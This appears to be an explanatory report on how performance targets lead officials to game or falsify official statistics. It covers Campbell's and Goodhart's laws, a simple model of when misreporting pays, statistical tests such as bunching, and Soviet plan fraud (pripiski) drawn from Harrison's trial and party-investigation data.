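# Performance Targets and the Falsification of Official Statistics

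## What falsification is, and what Campbell's and Goodhart's laws say

Official statistics are falsified when governments, or officials within them, report figures they know to be untrue. This is a particular danger under performance targets, where a minister, a province or a whole country has a stake in reaching a certain figure and also reports that figure. Changing the report may then be easier than changing the economy. Such targets have applied to factory output under central planning, budget deficits under a treaty limit, and economic growth in systems that use it to decide officials' promotions.

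Campbell's law and Goodhart's law describe different failures, though writers on the subject, who usually cite one or the other, often treat them as a single idea. Only Campbell's law, as he originally stated it, clearly covers the reporting of false numbers.

In this report, an official statistic is a figure that a public body compiles and issues as a true description of the country or area it governs. A target is a value the statistic has to reach, with a reward or penalty that depends on whether it does. The reporter is the person or body that supplies the figure. The judge is whoever rewards or penalises the reporter based on that figure, such as a planning ministry, a party committee, a treaty body or an electorate.

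### A plan of 100 and an output of 94

Suppose a province has to produce 100,000 tonnes of nails in a year. The province's industry department is the reporter and the national planning ministry is the judge. At the end of the year, the department adds up the weighing slips from its factories and gets 94,000 tonnes.

The department could have met the target as the ministry hoped, by running extra shifts at its factories to make six more units of the nails builders want. But because the plan measures output by weight, the factories could instead have switched to thick spikes, which are heavy and quick to make but which carpenters have not ordered. The measured output would then have been 100, and that figure would have been accurate.

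Suppose neither happened and the total is still 94. The rules for the statistic refer to "output" and leave open whether unpacked nails count. The department decides that they do, and six units of them bring the total to 100. This is reclassification, which means reaching the target by choosing definitions or accounting treatments that the rules allow or leave open. If the department instead just writes 100, that is falsification, which means reporting a figure known to be untrue under the rules for compiling it.

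Gaming is broader than falsification. It covers any way of meeting a target without achieving the judge's purpose in setting it, so it includes the spikes and the unpacked nails as well as the invented figure.

| What the department does | Finished nails that builders can use | Figure reported | True under the rules? | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces more | 100 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Produces useless spikes | 94 or fewer | 100 | Yes | Yes |
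| Reclassifies unpacked nails | 94 | 100 | Yes, on the reading chosen | Yes |
| Falsifies | 94 | 100 | No | Yes |

The ministry receives the same figure of 100 in each case, and falsification is not always the most wasteful case. A department that invents six units still leaves its province with 94 units of usable nails, whereas one that turns its machines over to spikes might leave it with 80. The invented figure is harmful because it makes the record false. The ministry will allocate nails that do not exist, and nobody can later recover the true figure of 94 unless someone kept the weighing slips. If the department made spikes instead, an inspector who asked for output by nail size would get a true answer.

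The rulebook determines whether an act is reclassification or falsification, so the same act can be either under different rules. If the rules count only packed nails, and the department knows this, counting the six unpacked units is falsification.

### Error, revision and intent

A report of 100 when the true figure is 94 does not by itself show that anyone lied, since a clerk may have entered one factory's return twice. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the social psychologist Donald T. Campbell (1976) borrowed from laboratory psychology a distinction between "variable error", or unreliability, and "constant error", or bias in one direction. Bias, like unreliability, can arise without falsification. Campbell noted that the United States census missed young adult Black men in particular, at a time when, by his account, hardly anyone used the census for political decisions,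 so hardly anyone had much reason to distort it.

Statistical offices often publish a first estimate from the returns they have and correct it when the rest arrive. This ordinary revision is not falsification. Suppose the department had returns from two thirds of its factories in December, estimated 100 by the usual method, and issued 94 in March. Both figures were honest when it issued them. The December figure would be a falsification if the department already had the 94 and held it back until the ministry had paid the bonuses. The test is therefore what the reporter knew when it issued the first figure. A long run of revisions that always go down, and always come after the judge has decided, would at least be a reason to investigate.

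Showing that a figure was falsified requires evidence that whoever reported it knew it was false. The best evidence would be an internal document that gives the total as 94 and predates the report of 100, an instruction to change the total, or testimony from the person who changed it. A departure from the written procedure only on the item that closes the gap would be somewhat weaker evidence.

Other evidence can show that a figure is wrong without showing intent. An independent measure, such as the railway's record of nails shipped, tracks the same quantity or one that moves with it, and the reporter does not control it. If the railway carried 94 and the warehouses are empty, the reported 100 is wrong, but the clerk's double entry could still explain it. Bunching is an excess of reports at or just above a target, with too few just below it. If forty provinces report 100 or 101 and none reports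 98 or 99, chance is an unlikely cause. But departments could produce the same pattern by working extra shifts to reach the target or by reclassifying, so bunching alone cannot distinguish effort from lying.

### Campbell's law

Campbell's paper was about evaluation research, which tries to find out whether social programmes work. He had presented a version of it at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Late in the paper he discussed statistics that had become a regular part of political decisions, such as the American unemployment and cost-of-living indices, and suggested thinking of them as like votes. He then stated what he called "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes"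 it is meant to monitor.

Campbell counted these as two laws, and the nail example shows why, since either problem can occur without the other. The claim about corruption pressures concerns the number itself, as when a department changes a 94 to 100, while the claim about social processes concerns the activity being measured, as when factories make spikes instead of useful nails.

Campbell came closest to testing his law when he compared vote totals with the census in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against voting fraud, while the census had few precautions, and those were easy to evade. Yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. He argued that votes had always affected jobs, money and power, while the census had not until recently, since for decades politicians had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral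 districts after each count. The comparison is a good one, but it is based on reputations rather than measured errors, and it doesn't show how much worse the vote totals would have been without the precautions.

Campbell's most detailed example is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. A 1966 study by Skolnick found that where superiors and the public judged police by this rate, officers left citizens' complaints off the record or held them back until the crime was solved. This was hard to check because no independent record of complaints existed. Plea bargaining could also distort the rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. Campbell also thought it well documented that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown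 on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police under-recorded offences or downgraded them to less serious categories.

Failing to record a complaint is falsification when the rules require it to be recorded. Downgrading an offence may be falsification or reclassification, depending on how much discretion the definitions of offences give the officer. The false confessions are harder to classify, because the officer who records one may not know it is false and has a strong incentive not to ask.

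In most of Campbell's other cases, nobody reports a false figure. Employment offices that rated staff by the number of cases they handled got hurried, ineffective interviews, and offices that rated them by placements found staff concentrating on the applicants who were easiest to place. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that private contractors, who were paid for gains in pupils' test scores, had taught the children the answers to items on the final test. The pupils did get the scores reported, and the contractors argued that the agreed goal was a better result on that one test. Soviet factories with a weight target made their heaviest products, and Campbell gave the example of a nail factory making the largest nails. Under a target for the number of items, the same factory would make the smallest.

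Campbell's last example is the American "body count" in Vietnam, which began as a reform. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been impossible to verify and too large to believe, so the military replaced them with a conservative count of enemy bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to rate battalions, and having bodies to count became an aim in itself. Campbell described the My Lai massacre as a product of this pressure, but that is his inference, since he cited no evidence about the motives of the officer he named. Even without that inference, the example shows that making a number easier to verify does not protect the activity it measures from distortion.

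These cases include a good deal of gaming but little proven falsification. The police records are almost the only support in the paper for citing Campbell's law as evidence that governments invent their statistics.

### Goodhart's law and Strathern's wording

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about a narrower subject, monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities had adopted a new way of managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a paper he gave in Sydney in 1975, calls the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy". His later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate quantity they could steer. They chose monetary aggregates, which are totals of the money in an economy, such as cash plus certain bank deposits. Each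 country tended to pick the total that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the totals that central banks had picked.

Goodhart said at the Sydney conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity here is the relationship between money and incomes, which breaks because people respond to the control. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's origins, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets. If the authorities hold down one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that the official total leaves out.

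Nobody in that story misreports anything. The central bank can count the deposits correctly, and the total still stops being a guide to inflation. The equivalent in the province would be a planner who notices that a thousand houses have been built for each unit of nails, and so sets a target for nails in order to get houses. The factories make spikes and the scales correctly show 100, but that figure no longer predicts how many houses are built.

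There is some evidence that targeting was the cause. A 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports work by Andersen on several developed economies. In each country, the targeted aggregate's relationship with the wider economy behaved differently from that of the untargeted ones, which suggests that people responded to the targeting. But there are two other possible explanations. Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 should have weakened such relationships anyway. Central banks had also chosen each aggregate for its unusually steady past, and something chosen because it has done best so far will on average do worse afterwards, even if nobody reacts to the choice.

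The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the spread of audit through British universities. According to McIntyre, she was following a discussion that Keith Hoskin published in 1996.

Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's and drops his hedge, "tend to". A measure can stop being "good" because it no longer predicts anything, which was Goodhart's point about money, or because someone has corrupted it, which was Campbell's point about crime records. Later writers have used this broader meaning. Parker, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, uses the law to predict that people will abuse and exploit the metrics of scientific evaluation. Radix UK's *Big data* takes it to mean that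 data used as a target "will become inaccurate". These predictions may be reasonable, but they are Campbell's. A writer who cites Goodhart's law to explain a falsified deficit is relying on Strathern's wording or on Campbell.

Campbell also seems to have noted the problem before Goodhart. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noted it first and Goodhart later did so independently.

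### Falsification among the Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to classify what had become a loose family of ideas. Their terms are abstract because they are meant to cover machine learning as well as public policy. A regulator has a goal, G, which it cannot observe, and acts on a metric, M, which it can. An agent is anyone else whose actions affect the result. In the province, the ministry is the regulator, the department is the agent, useful nails are G and the reported figure is M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G, and they describe four mechanisms by which this happens.

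The regressional effect is purely statistical. It arises when a metric M equals the goal G plus noise X, because selecting high values of M selects partly for high G and partly for high X. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will not be the best players. In the nail example, suppose that true outputs across many factories follow a bell curve with an average of 90, and that honest weighing errors average zero and are spread just as widely. Factories whose output is weighed at 100 will then have produced 95 on average. The best estimate is halfway between the reading and the overall average because output and error contribute equally to the spread.

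The figures from reporters who reached 100 will be too high on average even if every reporter is honest, so a high average alone doesn't prove intent. An auditor who finds a gap in this group should subtract the amount expected under honest reporting before suspecting anyone.

The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for the instrument. The causal effect occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, if a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site a large number of windmills, the windmills slow the wind. The adversarial effect occurs when an agent with its own aims breaks the link.

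Falsification involves the last two mechanisms at once. Manheim and Garrabrant call the act itself metric manipulation, in which someone sets M directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. They add in a footnote that this assumes the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent who answers to someone else, the case belongs with the adversarial effects.

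Among the paper's adversarial categories, a reporter who lies for a reward fits the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The paper calls this situation "supposed". In its notation, the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, so the agent keeps its old aims but now also wants the regulator's metric to be high. It then looks for ways to raise the metric. The spikes fit the standard version of the effect, in which the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed, here the weight of a single nail. The invented 100 is also a cobra effect, achieved through metric manipulation.

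Most of the cases that Campbell collected fall outside the category that Manheim and Garrabrant call "Campbell's law". They reserve the name for agents who act without any incentive from the regulator, simply because they know which metric it will use. But the Texarkana contractors were paid according to test scores, and the battalions in Vietnam competed on the body count, so both cases would be cobra effects in this scheme.

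### When the reporter is a state

The footnote about the teacher is important for governments because a government can be both regulator and agent. It is the regulator of its own provinces, but an agent in relation to its electorate or a treaty body that grades it. A single false figure can involve both roles, as when a ministry inflates a total to impress foreigners and the cabinet then uses it for planning.

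Suppose the province is now a country, and a treaty body expects 100. The government writes the rules for its own statistics, so in November it can decree that unpacked nails count as output, which makes the 100 true under those rules. If the government publishes the decree, the treaty body can see the change and subtract six. If it changes the rule quietly and presents the result as compiled in the old way, readers will compare it with last year's figure, which the government knows they should not do. This is falsification, even though an unpublished rule allows the new figure. So when a state is the reporter, the test has to be the rules it has published or accepted, and an outside body's rules are a firmer standard than the state's own.

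The government also employs the statisticians. It holds the weighing slips, drafts and instructions, and it controls the careers of the people who could testify about them. Because they all work inside one large organisation, it is also harder to tell who knew a figure was false. If provincial departments pad their returns and the national office adds them up in good faith, the national total is false, but the falsification took place in the provinces. An investigator who looks only in the capital will miss it.

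A company director who signs false accounts may face a prosecutor who can seize the ledgers, but a government may control the prosecutor, and a foreign judge may have no power to search its ministries. Documents that prove intent may therefore come out only after a change of government, or never. Until then, outsiders have independent measures and patterns such as bunching, which can show that a figure is not credible without showing who decided on it.

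The judge may also prefer not to find out that results are being manipulated. Goodhart adds this point to his 1975 remark in a later account, *Goodhart's law*. He writes that authorities that have set a target often feel an incentive to show that it is met, and may "forebear" when they perceive that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome. For example, a planning ministry that has promised the cabinet 100 units of nails has an incentive not to check their weight.

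### Why "law" is too strong

Campbell did not say how much use it takes to corrupt an indicator, or estimate how large the corruption would be. He wrote that the more people use an indicator, the more pressure it comes under, but an indicator can be under pressure without being falsified. He called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. It also covers only cases in which the corruption came to light, with no count of the indicators that people used just as heavily and did not corrupt. The cost-of-living index is an awkward case for him, because he names it among the statistics already in regular political use and a few pages later lists it with the census as "relatively immune to distortion". He sensibly thought researchers should study the institutions behind such figures, but this concedes that heavy use alone does not determine whether an indicator is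 corrupted.

Goodhart says in *Goodhart's law* that he intended the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and that he never expected people to use it seriously.

Later theory has made the claims more exact and more conditional. The part Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable, the regressional effect, needs no dishonesty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed, particularly on its tail, or how common very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. Their mathematics does not model officials' decisions to lie,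 so it applies only loosely to statistics, but the general conclusion seems right there too. If the ministry's inspectors would notice any padding above two units, most of a rise from 94 to 100 has to come from real production, whereas if nobody checks, the whole rise can be invented.

Neither Campbell's law nor Goodhart's law gives the probability that a department with 94 units will report 100, or how many it would report if the plan were 120. The answers depend on what the department gains by the report and what it risks, which vary a great deal from one target to another.

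## When a false report pays

A department with 94 units of nails and a plan of 100 has to weigh the reward for reporting 100 against the punishment it risks. In a simple model of this choice, let x be the true value and T the target. The judge pays a reward B for any report of T or more and nothing for a lower one. If the reporter inflates the figure by m, its expected punishment is (k/2)m², where k measures how strict the checking is. Reward and punishment are in the same units of money.

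The term is squared because the chance of discovery and the fine both grow with the size of the lie. Suppose each invented unit adds 2 percentage points to the chance that inspectors discover the lie and 100 to the fine. A lie of 3 units then has a 6 percent chance of costing 300, or 18 on average. A lie of 5 units has a 10 percent chance of costing 500, or 50 on average. These averages equal (k/2)m² when k is 4.

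A reporter whose true value is at or above T collects B honestly. Below T, honesty earns nothing, and neither does a lie that stops short of T. A lie that goes past T adds risk without adding reward. The only lie worth considering therefore closes the gap exactly, with m = T − x. It leaves the reporter with B − (k/2)(T − x)², so lying pays as long as

T − x ≤ √(2B/k).

With B = 50 and k = 4, the limit is √25, or 5. A department with 97 units risks 18 to gain 50, so it reports 100. A department with 94 would risk 72 to gain 50, so it admits the shortfall. If the ministry cuts its inspections and k falls to 2, the limit rises to about 7.1. The department with 94 now risks only 36, so it reports 100.

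If the plan were 120, the same department would face a gap of 26 and an expected punishment of 1,352 at k = 4, and would report 94. A harder target therefore increases lying only when it leaves more reporters just short. The ministry would have to quadruple the reward B to double the limit.

Soviet evidence gives some support to both main assumptions. Harrison (2010) reports in *Forging Success* that a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, which is close to an all-or-nothing reward. Emigrants interviewed by earlier researchers said that small deceptions were common and large ones dangerous, as they would be if punishment rises with the size of the lie. That rise matters more than its exact squared form, because with a flat penalty of 40 for every lie, a reporter would be as ready to invent 60 units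 as one.

The cost of falsifying a report, k, includes more than fines. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, also count damage to reputation, the technical cost of the deception and the psychological cost of lying. In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), the cost also depends on the individual's skill at gaming and discomfort with lying, so two officials under the same law can have different values of k.

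### Bunching and the empty band

Suppose there are ten provinces at each whole-number value from 85 to 115, and all face a target of 100 and a reward of 50.

| Value | Provinces truly at this value | Provinces reporting it, k = 4 | Provinces reporting it, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value from 85 to 92 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 93 and 94, each | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each value from 95 to 99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
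| 100 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Each value from 101 to 115 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At k = 4, the fifty provinces between 95 and 99 all report 100, which leaves a bunch of reports at the target and an empty band just below it. The width of the band shows the limit. Without identifying any province that lied, an outsider who sees that 95 to 99 are empty and 94 is not can work out that the reward is between 12.5 and 18 times k.

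A judge who knows the limit can also use it. If the ministry needs 100 units from each province, it can announce a target of 105. Provinces with 100 to 104 units will falsely report 105, while those below 100 would have to lie by more than the limit, so every province that passes has at least 100. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". Their general result assumes a different cost function, in which one large lie costs no more than the smaller steps that add up to it, but raising the target also works with the squared cost. The method suits a regulator who only has to pass or fail a car. It works poorly for an official statistic, because the published record shows 105 for provinces with anything from 100 to 105.

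### Rewards for rank

Many officials compete for promotion rather than work towards a fixed target. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed labour-market contests in which the employer fixes the prizes in advance and pay depends on the contestants' rank, not on how far apart they finish.

Suppose a promotion is worth 80, and each extra unit a province reports raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. An extra unit is then worth 8. The province keeps inflating until the added risk of one more unit, km, equals 8, so it adds m = 8/k units, or 2 when k = 4. This amount does not depend on the true value x, so a province with 94 reports 96 and one with 108 reports 110. The whole distribution moves up by 2 with no bunching or empty band, so an investigator who looked only for bunching would wrongly clear every province.

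The lies in this example are also futile, since no province's rank changes, but a province that reported honestly would fall behind. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes the same trap for people whose data feed a statistical model. They keep putting resources into manipulation that gains them nothing.

If every province adds 2, the judge can subtract 2. False reports do serious damage when provinces inflate by different amounts. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who inflate in proportion to their "gaming ability", and shows that the judge then cannot tell a good result from skilled manipulation. Suppose one province has 97 units and a k of 4, and reports 99. Another has 93 units, but its k is only 1 because its governor has friends in the inspectorate. It adds 8 and reports 101, so it ranks above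 the first province despite having fewer units.

Frankel and Kartik advise the judge to commit in advance to reacting less strongly to the figure than the data would seem to justify. Halving the reward per unit halves the size of every lie in the contest. Halving a threshold reward has less effect, since cutting B from 50 to 25 lowers the limit on a lie only from 5 to about 3.5.

### Hiding a good year

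The ratchet effect gives enterprises a reason to report too little. Planners often raise next year's target because this year's was exceeded, a practice that Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called "almost universal" in economic planning. An enterprise then has to weigh a higher reward now against a harder target later. It can hide its capacity because it generally knows more about its own productive possibilities than the planner does, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

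Weitzman's paper is about performance, which an enterprise can hold back without lying, but the same incentive applies to reports. Suppose a province produces 108 units this year and expects to produce 100 next year, and the ministry raises the target by half of any excess. An honest report of 108 sets next year's target at 104. The province will then have to overstate its output by 4 units to collect its reward, at a cost of 32.

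Inspectors probably look less hard for hidden output than for invented output, so let hiding h units cost only h²/2. If the province reports 104 this year, hiding 4 units costs it 8. Next year's target is then 102, and overstating output by 2 units to meet it costs another 8. The total is 16 instead of 32. Strong performers therefore under-report while weak ones over-report, and the published figures look steadier than actual output.

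The evidence for the ratchet effect is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect in the laboratory when firms did not have to compete for workers, but almost none when there was competition. A provincial official who can work for only one state seems closer to the first situation. However, *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) rejected the effect for senior managers, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Good performance was followed by targets that the managers found easier. The study measured how difficult targets seemed, but not whether anyone had hidden output.

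### Superiors and layers

So far, the judge in the model has wanted the truth. But a ministry that is itself judged by the total of its provinces' figures loses by exposing a false one. Harrison (2016) notes in *pripiski (plan fraud)* that ministerial superiors in the Soviet Union could share the credit for a factory's invented output. When a superior has a stake in the number, k is lower. If k falls from 4 to 1, the limit doubles from 5 to 10.

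Small lies can also compound into a large one as a figure moves up a hierarchy. Suppose a figure passes through four offices (township, county, prefecture and province) and each adds 3 percent to what it receives. A true total of 100 becomes 103, then 106.1, then 109.3, and reaches the capital as 112.6. The overstatement exceeds 12 percent because each office also adds 3 percent to the earlier exaggerations.

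Splitting a false increase among several offices also carries less total risk than having one office add it all, provided each office answers only for what it added. At k = 4, each of the four offices risks between 18 and 22, and together they risk about 79. A single office that added all 12.6 units would risk 315. The four offices can therefore turn a true total of 89 into a reported 100, although no single office would have covered a gap of 11. Perhaps none of the officials involved knows the size of the final error.

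Higher offices may discount the figures they receive. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found that each higher level of government in China reported slower growth than the weighted average of the regions below it. They took this as a sign that higher governments knew about the padding and adjusted for it. If the discount is predictable, however, lower offices can pad their figures further to offset it.

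### Do people lie whenever it pays?

In the model, a reporter lies whenever lying brings a net gain. But many people dislike lying, and some would refuse to do it for any reward they are likely to be offered.

Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, ran a self-reporting experiment with 115 participants at the University of Queensland, mostly undergraduates. Participants did a production task in which accidents could happen. They paid a $12 fine if they reported an accident; if they didn't, they faced a 50% chance of inspection and a $15 fine if caught, for an expected fine of $7.50. Hiding an accident therefore saved $4.50 on average, and the model predicts that almost nobody would report one.

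It came close. Participants reported 15 percent of accidents, 47 percent of them never reported one, and only 4 percent always did.

The same people behaved very differently in a second task, in which they had five minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten. They then paid themselves a dollar per solution from an envelope of 20 coins, and the experimenters promised not to look until everyone had left. Two-thirds took only what they had earned, giving up at least $10, although the model predicts that everyone will empty the envelope when there is no chance of punishment. Of the 38 who cheated, more than a third took just one extra dollar, and about ten took everything.

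A fine and an inspection rate may make dishonesty feel like an ordinary business risk, while taking coins from an envelope feels like theft, but this is a guess about motives, and the two tasks differ in other ways too. The form of the lie also appeared to matter. Half of the participants had to file a report after every round, so to hide an accident they had to state "I did not have an accident". The others could say nothing. Those who had to report every round disclosed 20 percent of their accidents, compared with 10 percent for those who could stay silent. The difference is statistically weak in a simple comparison (p = 0.09), but it remained when Friesen and Gangadharan controlled for other characteristics. If the same holds in government, officials should find it easier to leave a complaint out of the police record than to write down a false total.

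Dislike of lying enters the model as a fixed cost D, which the reporter bears for any lie, whatever its size. The limit becomes √(2(B − D)/k). With D = 32 it falls from 5 to 3, and anyone with a D above 50 never lies. If half the provinces in the table never lied, five would remain at each value from 95 to 99, and 35 would report 100 instead of 60. Real data should therefore show fewer reports just below the target, but still some. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) found that even when nobody could be caught individually, people in their experiment disguised their lies to keep a favourable image of themselves as honest and not greedy. For the same reason, a department head may report 101 rather than exactly 100.

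None of this shows how many officials would refuse to falsify figures. The students lied alone and for small sums, while an official may be following an instruction, helping colleagues and working in an office where everyone else does the same. Promotion by results can also select for dishonesty, because the governor who would not add 2 units in the ranking contest is not promoted.

### Four kinds of evidence

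An investigator without documents or witnesses can look at bunching, divergence from an independent measure, timing, and what happens when the reward or the checking changes.

Bunching alone cannot distinguish effort from lying, and the model shows why. The last column of the table, with 80 provinces at 100 and none from 93 to 99, could come about in three ways:

- Provinces cannot produce more, and k is 2. The department with 94 units invents 6.
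- Provinces can produce e extra units at a cost of 2e², and k is 4. The cheapest way to close the gap is half and half, so the department makes 3 more units and invents 3.
- Lying is impossible, and extra production costs e². The department makes 6 more units and its report is true.

The reports are identical in all three cases. According to *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024), separating real responses from misreporting requires third-party records or an explicit model of the misreporting.

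Even the amount of bunching is an estimate, because nobody observes what the reports would have looked like without the target. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), on money launderers who keep payments below the level that triggers an alert, sets out the usual assumptions that people manipulate in only one direction and by a limited amount, and that the distribution without manipulation is smooth enough to reconstruct from people too far from the threshold to manipulate. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) warns that a count within a range of values, such as all reports between 100 and 101, also includes people who would have been there anyway.

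Some bunching around thresholds is lawful. In Colombian public procurement, where staying below a threshold is an advantage, *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) estimates that there were 49,631 more contracting processes than expected at or just under the limit for small purchases. Of these, 12,561 had an estimated value exactly equal to the limit, which the law allows.

An independent measure, such as the railway's figures, can help separate the three cases. If the 80 provinces that reported 100 invented the whole difference, their true average is 96.5. If they invented half of it, the average is 98.25, and if they worked for all of it, the average is 100. Suppose the railway's figures are typically wrong by 10 units for any one province. They are then almost useless for judging a single province, but their average over 80 provinces is typically wrong by only about 1.1. That average can distinguish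 pure invention from pure effort, but it can't identify the mixed case with confidence.

The measure must also track the right thing. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares Chinese cities' reported output with the light satellites record at night, which it calls an imperfect proxy. A city that moved from steelmaking to software might wrongly appear to have falsified its output. But useless spikes would pass the railway's test, because they weigh as much as the report says.

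A false figure has to be ready when results are judged, so a jump just before the deadline is suspicious. In Cheliabinsk, by Harrison's account, builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, and officials accepted some blocks without roofs in the last days of the year. But people also work hardest before a deadline, so an investigator can use the timing to choose which month to examine but has to check the buildings themselves to find out whether the report was false.

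The fourth kind of evidence is usually the most informative. If the ministry doubles its inspections and k rises from 4 to 8, the limit falls from 5 to about 3.5, and provinces that had been reporting 100 go back to reporting 95 and 96. Nothing has changed at their factories, so the change must be in the reporting. *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* describes a field experiment of this kind with 599 applicants for welfare benefits in Indonesia. A short message threatening verification, which could hardly have changed what the applicants owned, made them less likely to under-report their assets. An honesty pledge had no significant effect.

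Changes in the reward are harder to interpret, because a smaller bonus reduces honest effort as well as lying. Governments also tend to change several things at once, such as the inspectors, the definitions and the officials in charge, and any of these could affect the figures. The study of Chinese cities concluded that outside scrutiny, in the form of disclosure on social media, could either reduce or increase the manipulation of output figures, depending on how engaged citizens were.

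## Production quotas in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy on output targets, and the managers who had to meet them also reported the results. The Politburo set priorities, planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories and farms. A factory usually had to produce goods worth a certain amount at fixed prices, while a farm had to deliver a certain weight of potatoes or meat.

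The quotas had the force of law, so a manager who falsely claimed to have met one committed the crime of "deception of the state". But a director who admitted narrowly missing the plan lost a large monthly bonus, in individual cases as much as twice the basic salary, according to a 1957 study by the economist Joseph Berliner that Harrison cites. The rest of the management team shared the gains from success, so they had a reason to help the director hide a failure.

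Soviet managers who missed a quota could hide the shortfall by adding fictional goods to their reports. Russians called these additions *pripiski*, or "add-ons", and the word came to mean the whole practice. In Harrison's example, a steelworks with a plan of 100 tons delivers 70 and reports 100, so the *pripiski* are 30 tons. The state purchaser knows at once that it is 30 tons short. A customer waiting for steel is much harder to fool than a planning ministry that sees only a number, so managers who lied on any scale usually had to persuade the customer to lie as well.

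### Trials and party investigations

On 16 July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree on *pripiski*, which criticized prosecutors and courts for their "liberalism" towards offenders. Courts around the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months, typically sent them to prison, and sentenced four to death. By the late spring of 1947 the trials had almost stopped. The campaign was tiny by Stalin's standards. In 1948 alone, courts sentenced more than 300,000 people to six years or more in prison under a 1947 law on the theft of state property.

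The first of Harrison's two datasets consists of short summaries of 59 of the trials, which republican justice ministries sent to Moscow. The second comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party, and the courts could not try them until the party had expelled them. The commission's files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, and the investigators considered the fraud proven in 88 of them.

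The average fraud was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, with medians of about 22 and 16 percent. These figures rest on only 10 trials and 29 investigations, because the other records don't give the size of the fraud as a share of the plan. The plan could also be monthly or annual, and a factory that falls 44 percent short in one month has missed less than 4 percent of a year's output.

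Even so, the losses were large. The average loss to the state in the party cases was nearly 1.7 million rubles, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 rubles. A few very large cases raise that average, but the median was still 329,000 rubles.

Managers who lied rarely claimed more than they needed to. In the 16 party cases that give the false percentage, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent, although the rewards for exceeding the plan were generous. The simple model of the reporter's choice predicts that managers would exaggerate only enough to meet the target, and the ratchet effect gave them a further reason not to claim more.

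### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager made up the difference between real output and the plan.

| Type | How the manager covered the gap | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Used reserves hidden from the planners | 5 | 20% | 3% (1 case) |
| Coinsurance | Reported unfinished goods as finished, with the buyer's consent, and delivered them later | 21 | 0% | 7% (12 cases) |
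| Simple fraud | Reported missing or substandard goods and never made them good | 15 | 20% | 17% (4 cases) |
| Joint venture | Arranged with the buyer to record sales of goods that did not exist, or to count the same goods twice | 23 | 96% | 18% (9 cases) |

He left another 31 cases unclassified, and some cases count under more than one type.

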